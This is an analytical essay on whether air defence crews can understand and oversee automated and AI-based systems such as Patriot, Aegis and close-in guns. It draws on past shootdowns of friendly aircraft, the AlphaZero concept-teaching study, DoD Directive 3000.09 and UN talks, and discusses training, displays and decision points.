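In Go, the rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board and the winner is undisputed. AlphaGo could play itself thousands of times, and each result showed whether a strange move had worked. An air defence crew may not know what weapons the enemy has, whether its own data link is working or who is in the sky. The enemy can also change tactics after seeing what the machine does.

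War provides far fewer results to learn from. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 100 cases, testers need about 300 representative cases in a row without an error (0.99^300 is about 5%). US Patriot units fired on only eleven targets during the invasion of Iraq. Peacetime traffic includes plenty of friendly aircraft on which to test labels but almost no enemy missiles, so a system can have an excellent record of identifying friendly aircraft and hardly any record of identifying missiles.

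Deciding which interceptor to fire at which incoming missile resembles a game, because it depends mostly on speeds, ranges and remaining stock, and a computer can compare far more combinations than a person can. An operator therefore has more reason to trust a strange allocation of interceptors than a strange identification of an aircraft. Recognising a returning friendly jet may depend on knowing that its transponder is damaged or that its route changed late, and the machine may have no data on either. Even the allocation depends on people having correctly told the computer how much each defended place is worth.

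### Defer, ask for a reason, or forbid

Some officers would defer to a proven system even if nobody could explain its advice. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) uses an example from the American Civil War, when General Grant planned in 1863 to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. General Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look just as reckless, and argue that a commander who rejects whatever he can't understand may lose to an enemy who follows such advice. An explanation might not help, because a machine can give a plausible one that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

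This argument is strongest when the record is long and the conditions are familiar. In the worked example above, the operator who always deferred made 990 correct decisions, while the one who always trusted himself made 900.

But Vicksburg is a selected case. People are less likely to draw parables from reckless-looking plans that failed, so the story can't show how often such a plan deserves trust. Sherman also knew Grant and could argue with him. And a system is proven only for the conditions in which people have tested it. Patriot's record against missiles in 1991 didn't show how it would respond to a Tornado jet coming in to land.

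Hill and Blair propose checking an AI's advice rather than trusting it blindly. Several independently developed AIs would analyse the same problem, much as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data. The commander would receive advice the AIs agreed on, and any disagreement would alert a person to look closer. Machines can make this comparison quickly enough for air defence. The value of the check depends on how independent the AIs are. Three AIs using data from one radar could agree on a false track, as the Patriot units apparently did in 2003.

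Others want a reason before they act. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, quotes a soldier who expected a punch in the face if he told his commander to follow a plan because "the computer said so". Hawkins suggests letting staff question a plan and work through it with the machine. The commander accepts the risk, and a reason gives him something to test. If the computer labels a track a missile because of its speed, an operator can look up the speed.

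Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, objects that explanations have repeatedly made people defer more without making them more accurate. He argues that an explanation mainly persuades an operator who doesn't know how to find the right answer that the machine did a lot of analysis, and that an operator who does know doesn't need one. The last claim goes too far, because an operator may know how to check a track's speed, height and IFF history but have time for only one of them, and a reason can direct him to the one that matters. A reason is useful to the extent that it names a fact he can check against another source, such as "no friendly aircraft has a planned route here" rather than "the flight path matches known threats".

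Some recommendations cannot be explained briefly. Breaking Defense quotes an expert who told a conference at the Army War College that the proof behind an AI's plan can be too large for any human to look through. The operator of a close-in gun has no time to read even a one-sentence explanation.

The strictest position is to bar a machine's advice wherever nobody can check the reason for it. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, come close to this without calling for a ban. They argue that a person who can verify the result independently must do so, because a learning system cannot reliably detect its own errors and may present them with full confidence. In one of their hypothetical examples, a system gives a site high priority because it resembles hostile sites from earlier wars, but an officer who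 knows the area recognises that civilians now use it for supplies. Without such an officer, human approval would be a formality, like the French aircrew's answers on their first flight, which were no better than chance.

A general ban on engagements that nobody can check would be hard to justify at sea. A crew that switched off its close-in gun for this reason would have no last defence against a missile six seconds away. Human judgement can't always be checked either, because an experienced operator may sense that a track is wrong without being able to say why.

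A narrower ban avoids much of this difficulty. A navy could let the gun fire without individual checks in an area it has cleared of friendly aircraft, because people have done the checking beforehand, but forbid this when its own jets are returning. For a system such as Patriot, where operators have a minute to spare, a military could require one independent fact before anyone fires at a track that might be an aircraft with people on board.

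Any such rule also has to cover what to do if the minute runs out and the check is still inconclusive, because otherwise the system's mode will determine whether it fires.

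## Whether more capable AI widens the gap

Patriot's rules for labelling a track exist in writing, and an instructor with the right clearance could teach them. More capable AI may take away even that possibility. The argument that it will do so has five premises:

1. Newer systems learn their criteria from data instead of following written rules.
2. They weigh more inputs than a person can follow.
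3. They change with each update.
4. Their best advice departs further from human habit.
5. Faster attacks leave less time to question that advice.

If all five premises are true, crews will understand the machine less and have more reason to follow its advice. But the premises do not all apply to the same systems, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### A threshold and a trained network

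People choose the thresholds in a written rule, and an operator can learn them in a minute. Under the broad invented envelope used earlier, the computer labels a track a missile if it flies at 250 metres per second or more and descends at 5 degrees or more. The operator can work out that a jet flying at 240 metres per second will not be labelled a missile, however steeply it descends.

Engineers train a learning system on thousands of recorded tracks with the correct labels. A training program adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. A very simple system might score each track as 0.04 × (speed − 250) + 0.5 × (angle − 5) and label it a missile if the score is above zero. When engineers later retrain it on new recordings, the weights might change from 0.04 and 0.5 to 0.05 and 0.4.

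| Descending jet | Written rule | Learned, first version | Learned, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 m/s at 6° | Missile | Missile (+0.9) | Missile (+0.9) |
| 240 m/s at 6° | Aircraft | Missile (+0.1) | Aircraft (−0.1) |
| 260 m/s at 4° | Aircraft | Aircraft (−0.1) | Missile (+0.1) |
| 230 m/s at 7° | Aircraft | Missile (+0.2) | Aircraft (−0.2) |

The learned system has no safe speed, because a steeper descent can make up for a lower speed. An instructor could still teach the first version by explaining that each extra degree of descent counts the same as an extra 12.5 metres per second of speed. After the update, a degree counts the same as only 8 metres per second, and three of the four jets get a different label.

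A real network may have millions of weights, and the effect of one input depends on the others, so no instructor could summarise its behaviour in a sentence. Testers have to discover it by feeding in tracks and recording the labels, but they cannot try every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs with only five possible values each give about 95 trillion combinations (5^20), which would take three years to test at a million per second.

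Testers therefore try a sample and assume that future tracks will resemble it. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the danger with a curve that a program has fitted through 11 points. The fitted curve is close to the true one where the points are dense, but can be far off in a gap between them. The program still gives an answer in the gap, with no sign that the answer is less reliable there. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how programs that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A network trained to recognise drones over the Red Sea could fail in the same way against a different enemy.

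Written rules have helped crews less than this comparison suggests. The Army kept Patriot's point values secret and did not teach crews that the computer could confuse a jet with a missile. An operator mainly needs to know which situations make errors more likely, and testers can measure that for a network too. They could run 10,000 recorded landings through it and tell crews how many it labelled as missiles. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that such methods need extra computing power and expertise, and that many existing systems lack them.

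### Which systems have learned components

The US Navy's Aegis is the clearest example of a fielded air defence system with learned components. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) explains that specialists on shore analyse data from a ship's missions to update files of weights, which help the radar separate real threats from other tracks. The company also credits machine learning with improving how Aegis tracks threats and identifies the best weapon against them. This is a manufacturer's description of its own product, and it includes no error rates.

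Other machine-learning systems used in war do different jobs. *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, describes software that analyses drone video and can detect Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds. In *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026), the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command describes a similar success in the war with Iran. This is his opinion, not a measured result, and his command flies aircraft rather than defending airspace.

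Several more systems were being tested. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that a contractor had trained algorithms for the Army's counter-drone command software on years of live-fire data and tried them in Arizona. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* covers trials of a turret called Edda, which is closer to a close-in weapon. On land, soldiers tried software that had learned to recognise tanks (Edwards, 2025, *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*).

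Much of the rest is still only planned. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still inviting companies to propose AI that would turn scattered sensor data into warnings of missile and space threats. It also lists two partnerships between weapons makers and AI firms, which are agreements to develop systems that crews cannot yet use. *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (Defense News, 2025) reports a plan to use AI so that fewer people are needed to run a planned missile shield for the United States.

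All these systems recognise objects or combine sensor data. Language models, which produce text and can discuss a plan with an officer, have played a smaller part. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025) reported that such models could not yet reason about space or follow events in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan. Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade had introduced AI throughout its staff, similarly said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* that the models did not really understand three-dimensional space. In December 2025 the Army was still building prototypes of AI for command and control, according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli,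 2025) describes COA-GPT, a language-model planning aid, as experimental.

Those judgements of language models date from 2025. The models have improved a great deal since, so the weakness in spatial reasoning may not last. For now, the premise that the criteria are learned holds for part of Aegis and several systems in trials, but the identification scoring in Patriot's published manuals still consists of written rules.

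### More inputs and faster updates

The IBCS network combines data from many sensors into a single air picture, according to the U.S. Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*. The missile-warning software that the Pentagon wants would add live video, satellite images and secret intelligence reports to radar data, which is more information than anyone could follow as it arrived.

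More inputs also make some mistakes less likely. The battery that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air picture, which a network like IBCS could have provided. But a combined picture makes a label harder to check, because an operator who doubts it needs a fact that the machine has not already used. If the computer has used every radar, data link and IFF reply, the operator may be left with only a flight plan or a call to another unit. A system with 50 inputs can still be easier to check than one with 5, if the operator has a good source that the larger system lacks.

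The premise about frequent updates has strong support. Lockheed Martin says that applying lessons from a mission to Aegis once required a software update that took weeks or months, but now takes days or hours. If the Navy replaced the AI model's weights once a week, a ship on a nine-month deployment would go through about 39 versions. The Army's training did not keep up with Patriot's software even when there were only four versions in more than ten years. Lockheed Martin describes automated testing of the updates but not how crews find out what has changed.

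Operators need no lesson on some updates, such as one whose new weights only remove false echoes from waves. A learned system also does not usually change while it is running. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that engineers normally fix the weights before deployment, so a test result stays valid until the next update.

That may change, because the Navy and Lockheed Martin want to move the processing on board and bring the learning close to real time. Two ships that had tracked different traffic could then label the same aircraft differently. Testers on shore might also be examining a version that a ship had already replaced.

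### Stranger advice and shorter deadlines

Hill and Blair argue that the more creative an AI's advice is, the harder commanders will find it to understand. Besides move 37, they cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that mastered the computer game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found "unimaginably unusual". Their examples come from games, and they do not measure whether more creative advice is harder to understand.

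The argument does not work well for identification. Suppose an operator is right 90% of the time and his errors are independent of the machine's. He will disagree with an 80% accurate machine on 26% of yes-or-no questions, but with a 99% accurate one on 11%. A more accurate machine therefore surprises him less often, although it is more likely to be right when it does.

The argument that more capable AI widens the gap is more convincing for plans. Peck notes that interceptors are expensive and scarce, so operators must decide quickly where to use them. A computer that can compare millions of allocations may well find one that no officer would have considered, and a more powerful computer may find stranger ones.

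Commanders will also feel pressure to accept such plans. In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), the Ukrainian official predicts that the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" will have the advantage. But Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic.

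Many slow targets arriving together can leave an operator as little time for each as a fast missile would. Suppose a radar detects a drone 5 kilometres away, flying towards the operator at 50 metres per second. The operator has 100 seconds to examine it. If 50 such drones arrive together, he has an average of 2 seconds for each. The US military's counter-drone demonstration in June 2024 used up to 50 incoming threats at once, according to Breaking Defense.

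Software also takes time to produce results. The Pentagon wants its missile-warning software to do so within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. That delay would hardly matter to a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. The crew of a close-in gun already has no time to question a classification, so faster attacks change little for them.

### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

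A machine's choices may stop seeming strange if people can learn from it why they work. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the best chess players in the world could learn from AlphaZero in this way. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

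The researchers compared move sequences that AlphaZero preferred with ones it considered and rejected. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two, and called each pattern a concept. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. He then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Finally, he tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to him. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

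| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. In one puzzle, most players would have attacked the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. One grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle "not natural", though he could explain why it was useful.

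The study shows that people can learn some machine knowledge, but not how much. The filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the filter for novelty removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Many of the discarded concepts were probably ordinary chess knowledge or applied to only one position, but the players never saw any that the weaker program could not learn. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have started looking for odder moves.

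*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that after the teaching, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suspect that the players fell back on familiar strategies. An air defence operator under pressure could do the same, even after learning why the machine's advice was sound.

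Crews could learn from examples in much the same way, by studying tracks with the system's labels and what the objects turned out to be. But the grandmasters had long careers, plenty of time for each puzzle and a board that showed every piece. They also studied one fixed version of AlphaZero. If a crew's system got new weights every week, the crew might be learning how a version no longer in use behaves.

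### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians had to deal with surprising advice from AI in 2026, but they could check it. In October OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero, so the work doubles each time *n* grows by a fixed amount. The AI found a method whose number of steps grows more slowly.

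The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the reaction in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Within days, two researchers posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommended one of them to anyone who wanted to understand the result. He had not gone through the proof himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

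So people could rely on the result before they understood it. Anthropic found its own proof, and according to the web page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Lean has checked the result but people understand only "some parts" of the paper. A person can also check a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the idea behind it, he "had nothing". He understood it only years later, when he helped to write a different proof.

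Even when software checks a proof's logic perfectly, people still have to check that it proved the intended statement and work out whether the result is useful. For *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the statement that the proof checker Lean had verified and confirmed that it expressed the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker limit on the running time. He also calculated that the new method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result is correct and important to theorists, but it does not help anyone solve a real problem faster.

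The most important question for an air defence crew is whether a track is a missile. No program can check the answer the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, because it depends on what is in the sky and cannot be derived from agreed premises. A program could prove that the software never fires at a track with a valid encrypted IFF reply. That guarantee would be useful, and an operator could understand it without knowing anything about the network. But it would not have saved the Tornado, which sent no reply, or the F/A-18, which was not the track the battery was engaging.

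Mathematicians also had days, and a mistake would only have wasted their time. A crew has seconds or a minute and cannot take back a missile once it has hit. But crews can copy the study that came afterwards. After a battle, analysts could examine a strange recommendation, find out why it worked or failed, and give other crews a simple account of it before the next battle.

### Fewer errors and better teaching

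A more accurate system gives the operator fewer errors to catch. If new weights cut false missile labels from ten a month to one, friendly aircraft are safer even if the crew doesn't understand the system any better. But, as with Patriot, the crew then sees fewer of the failures it has to recognise.

Language models could help crews with written rules. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case could have learned what his order would do from a model with access to the manual and the current settings, if he had thought to ask. Operators could also use the model to check whether a no-fire zone was active. These questions have definite answers, so the Army could test the model on thousands of them beforehand.

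It is riskier to ask a language model why a separate network labelled a track as a missile, because the model may give a plausible reason that the network did not use. Probasco and colleagues also worry about products that companies advertise as an all-purpose "battle buddy" for tasks ranging from identifying enemy units to sending orders to a drone. A conversational manner encourages users to treat such a product as a companion and give it jobs nobody has tested it for. Probasco and colleagues recommend limiting each tool to a defined set of tasks.

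Simulators could help operators understand learned criteria. Engineers can load a network's actual weights into a simulator and let operators try tracks they would rarely meet on watch. Before an update, testers could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and show operators only the tracks whose labels changed, which in the small example above would be three jets. A short session might be worthwhile, since 45 minutes of practice roughly halved the error rate in the experiment with French aircrew, although that experiment did not involve a changing classifier.

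### When the gap widens, narrows or stops mattering

Whether the gap widens depends heavily on how a military manages the system. It will widen if engineers update the model faster than anyone can test it and brief the crews, or if commanders use the system in conditions unlike those in its training data. It will also widen if a military treats better software as a reason to shorten training, as the US Army did with Patriot.

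The gap can narrow even if nobody understands the network's weights, but the network has to stay unchanged long enough for crews to learn its weaknesses. Testers also have to report those weaknesses as situations an operator can recognise, such as a jet descending towards a friendly airfield. The operator then needs a minute or so and a source of information that the machine has not used. These conditions are realistic for a system like Patriot, but much less so for a ship facing 50 drones.

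Understanding matters less in individual engagements if the machine hardly ever makes mistakes. Suppose it mislabels 1 track in 100,000, and an operator wrongly overrides 1 correct label in 1,000. Over 100,000 tracks, he would add about 100 errors and could correct at most one, so he would do better not to interfere. But testers would need about 300,000 representative tracks without a single mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was that low, and the figure could suddenly stop being valid if an enemy found a weakness in the network.

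The crew of a close-in gun can rely only on what they know beforehand, whether the gun follows written rules or a trained network. If it uses a network, the officer who decides when to leave it in automatic mode needs to know which conditions the testers covered and whether anyone has changed the network's weights since the tests.

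## What operators are required to know and what has been tried to help them

An officer who leaves a gun in automatic mode needs to know what its testing covered, and US policy already requires the armed services to teach crews something similar. That policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies both to weapons that can select targets by themselves and to those that leave the selection to an operator, so it covers Patriot in both of its firing modes.

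### The American directive

Each service must certify "that operators have been trained in system capabilities" and in doctrine and tactics. It must also review its training periodically so that crews and their commanders know the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

The directive requires screens and controls to "be readily understandable to trained operators" and to give "transparent feedback on system status". Its example of an understandable screen is one that shows "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". Three of the shootdowns involved failures closely matching those described in these clauses.

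| Requirement | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Operators understand the system's limitations | Tornado, 2003: the Army had not taught crews that the computer could take a jet for a missile |
| The screen separates the operator's actions from the system's | F/A-18, 2003: bringing a launcher to ready made it fire |
| The system gives clear feedback on its status | *Gettysburg*, 2024: the new watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning |

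The Pentagon issued the first version of the directive in 2012, so only the *Gettysburg* shootdown happened while these rules or similar ones applied.

A service can comply with the directive even if its operators understand little. The certificate covers training, and the directive sets no pass mark for knowing when a system goes wrong. The Patriot unit that prepared for the 2006 software trial missed its performance objectives, but because it had completed its training events, its commander could truthfully have certified that the operators were trained.

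Training can also fall behind software updates. After a weapon's initial trials, any change to it must go through further testing, and testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI components with new data. Training, however, needs only periodic review. A service could therefore change a model every week and test each version, but revise the operators' course only once a year.

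The directive also exempts many air defence weapons from its most senior check. Before the military fields most autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that operators have adequate training and understandable controls. They need not verify this for a supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Phalanx fits this description, as does Patriot in automatic mode when it defends a base against missiles.

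The services' own duties and ordinary procurement rules still apply under the exemption. But it removes a check on training for the crews who have the least time to make up for poor training. It also relies on the operator being able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is doubtful for a gun that opens fire six seconds after detecting a target.

### A standard under revision

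The directive's wording may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, and was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

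The memorandum mainly aims to get AI into use faster, but it also orders a curriculum to teach national security staff what current AI can and cannot do. A general course would not teach a Patriot operator which jets his computer mislabels. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, people with a little general background in AI followed an algorithm's advice more than people with none did, so a short course might even make crews trust the machine more.

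Congress was also considering changes. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's draft would have the Pentagon study how using AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This study could help air defenders more than another definition would, because Patriot operators' skill at tracking aircraft had already declined by 2003.

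### "Positive" and "appropriate" control

The directive's main requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed meaning. Just Security reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

Hawley similarly complained that nobody had clearly defined "positive human control". He describes a person as "in the loop" if they make all or most of the decisions, and "on the loop" if the system acts and they step in when necessary. Without a clear definition, either person could claim to have positive control, and so could a commander who set the system's zones an hour earlier and then left the room.

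The Army's use of standby launchers in 2003 shows the problem with such a loose term. An officer could start an engagement with an order meant only to prepare for one, even though keeping launchers on standby sounded like more human control. A usable definition would have to state which decision the person makes, what he must know to make it, and how long he has.

International negotiators face the same problem. For more than ten years, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 from the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Read literally, this would include Patriot in automatic mode, although states may not intend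 to cover missile defences.

The experts also argued over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). They adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the group's chair later told delegates at a United Nations meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text, which was not yet public.

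The agreement is a set of elements for a possible treaty, so it does not oblige any country to train operators. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. The next step was a conference of the convention's members in November.

### Three conditions for meaningful control

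Bode and Watts want international law to make their three conditions for meaningful control hard limits on what states may build. The conditions are that operators understand the system, understand the situation and can question the output.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked more closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude from this that automation has left operators with a role that is small but "impossibly complex". They also worry that decades of using such weapons have led governments to accept that role as normal. Negotiators might then write a treaty that treats a nominal human presence as enough.

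People can also control a weapon through its design and through limits on where and when it operates. Bode and Watts consider these controls important but insufficient, because they think what the operator can do at the moment of use is decisive. This standard is demanding, and its consequences differ sharply between weapons.

| Condition | Patriot crew with a minute | Close-in gun crew with six seconds |
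|---|---|---|
| Working understanding of the system | Useful before and during the engagement | Useful only beforehand |
| Understanding of the situation | Crew can add to it by radio or data link | Crew must have it beforehand |
| Capacity to question the output | A few checks, if the crew knows which | Practically none |

The last condition, if applied strictly to each engagement, would rule out a close-in gun in automatic mode. A state could accept that for a gun guarding a quiet base, but a warship's captain could not reasonably accept it during a missile attack, because a crew that insists on questioning each target gives up its last defence.

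### Who has to understand the weapon

An alternative view is that the organisation as a whole must understand the weapon, but no single person has to. Designers know why they chose a rule, testers know how often it fails, commanders know where friendly forces are, and operators know which settings are in force.

The directive's wording allows this, because it requires technology that is transparent to "relevant personnel", who need not include the operator at the console. Some such division is unavoidable, since no operator can repeat years of testing.

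A ship might be expecting its helicopter back at 22:10. The designer of the ship's gun knows that lowering the minimum target speed to catch drones also lets the gun target slow helicopters. A tester has seen the gun track a helicopter on its landing approach. The flight controller knows when the helicopter will arrive, and the gun's operator knows that the gun is in automatic mode. All four may do their jobs correctly, and the gun may still shoot down the helicopter.

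An officer who has all four facts by 22:09 can remove the danger by taking the gun out of automatic mode. He doesn't need a degree in radar engineering or time to think during the engagement. The argument for shared understanding is therefore convincing for a close-in gun, provided somebody brings the knowledge together before choosing the settings.

Organisations have often failed to tell operators about known faults. The Army's tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the warning did not reach the crews. Directive 3000.09 requires training for operators and commanders, but a more direct way to address this failure would be to require testers to tell crews about each known fault, with a named person responsible.

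Shared understanding works less well for Patriot, because some of the important facts appear only during the engagement. No designer or tester is in the shelter when a track changes from "unknown" to "missile", so someone in the crew has to recognise that the system can label a descending jet a missile, and know what to check. Bode and Watts are therefore right about weapons that give operators a minute to decide, but their standard is hard to apply when operators have only seconds.

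### Training for decisions

The US Army has tried to teach this kind of judgement with software. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a set of computer-based lessons intended to let new Patriot crew members practise the reasoning that experts develop over a career.

The researchers interviewed experienced soldiers and trainers to find out which events in an air battle force a crew to make a decision. They built scenarios around those events as part of an imaginary mission in the south-eastern United States. Trainees see radar pictures and information about the mission, choose what to do, and then get a review of their choices.

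Soldiers from an air defence brigade at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried the lessons and rated their own understanding and skills before and after. Their ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six.

The six significant results are unlikely to be due to chance. If the lessons had no effect, 11 tests at the 5% level would produce an average of about 0.5 false positives. But the same soldiers gave all the ratings, and those who enjoyed the course may have given higher ratings throughout. The French aircrew's own ratings of how much easier their task had become did not show which group had learned to do it better.

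The trial therefore shows that soldiers thought the lessons helped them, but not that they would make fewer mistakes at a Patriot console. The participants were assistants and warrant officers, whereas the tactical control officer, who usually decides whether to fire, may be a lieutenant fresh out of training, as in the Tornado case.

Secrecy limits what such a course can teach. Graves and colleagues used only unclassified material and found that soldiers could practise decisions without an exact copy of Patriot. The lessons are therefore easy to distribute, but they cannot include the speeds and angles at which the real computer mislabels a jet. They cover how to reason about a situation more than how the machine works, though soldiers had ranked not understanding the machine as the more harmful gap.

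Classified simulators could fill that gap with hard cases. Unlike drills, which test whether a crew follows the right steps quickly, these test its judgement when the steps are not enough to reach a decision. The choice of cases matters because if every strange track in an exercise turns out to be a friendly jet, crews will learn to hold fire whenever something looks strange.

Instructors can avoid this by using matched pairs of cases. Suppose two tracks have the same missile label, the same speed and no IFF reply, but a friendly jet is due on the route of only one of them. A crew that always fires or always holds fire gets one case wrong. Only a crew that checks the route gets both right. Instructors would also need to keep changing the deciding fact, or crews would memorise it.

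The closest experimental support comes from the French aircrew, who improved after 45 minutes of practice with feedback. But half the statements they judged were false, whereas a Patriot crew has to stay ready to question a computer that is nearly always right.

Even an excellent crew needs time to use what it has learned. If each check takes 15 seconds and deciding and acting takes another 10, a crew with a minute has time for three checks, while a crew with 20 seconds doesn't have time for any.

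### Clearer displays

A better display can save some of that time. An operator who has to open a page of data to find a track's speed may not do it under pressure, as in the F/A-18 case. With the speed, height and recent path next to the label, the operator could make those checks almost immediately. The display could also show how close the track came to getting a different label.

There is still little independent evidence from Patriot's newer equipment that this works. The Pentagon's test office criticised the equipment's usability after the PDB-8 trials but published no error rates. A fair trial would give crews of equal skill the same tracks on the old and new screens and count both wrongful launches and missed missiles. Soldiers' preferences would be a poor substitute because, like their ratings of a course, they don't measure performance.

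The Weapon Safe feature requires consent to each engagement. Judging from its design, it would help even a tired or poorly trained officer, because he would no longer have to remember a dangerous rule, but it gives him no new information about whether the target is real.

Status warnings have a similar limit, because a screen can warn the crew about a failed IFF receiver only if the computer detects the failure. On *Gettysburg*, the equipment sometimes showed old replies or attached them to the wrong tracks, and a computer that accepts such data as valid will display it without warning. Crews still need an independent way to check the display, such as asking a friendly aircraft to identify itself and comparing its answer with the screen.

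More information can also slow people down. Patriot's operators already have tables, queues and several kinds of label to read. Adding ten facts to every track may help an operator judge one doubtful target but overwhelm him when 50 drones arrive. The display would have to highlight the one or two facts most likely to expose a mistake, and someone would have to study the mistakes first to know which facts those are.

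### Decision points during an engagement

Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automatic mode has few "decision leverage points" suggests a different remedy, adding more of them. Directive 3000.09 requires one such point. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

Designers could also require the operator's consent where a mistake is more likely. The computer might fire by itself at a track that closely matches a missile but need consent if the match is poor or a friendly aircraft is due nearby. This would focus the operator's attention on doubtful cases.

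In the earlier example of 50 drones, the operator had an average of 2 seconds for each. If the computer can safely handle 45 of them and leaves only the other 5 for him to decide, he has an average of 20 seconds for each.

The calculation depends on the word "safely". In the F/A-18 case that Hawley describes, the system would have put the false track in the group that needed no consent if it had matched the track to a missile with high confidence. A decision point based only on the computer's confidence cannot catch mistakes the computer makes with high confidence. It would work better if it also used independent information, such as flight plans or another type of sensor.

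Designers must also choose what happens if the operator doesn't respond. Firing by default protects the battery but treats hesitation as consent, while holding fire protects friendly aircraft but lets a missile through if the operator is busy. Neither choice is right for every target, so a battery might reasonably fire by default at a steeply falling ballistic missile and hold fire when the track could be a jet.

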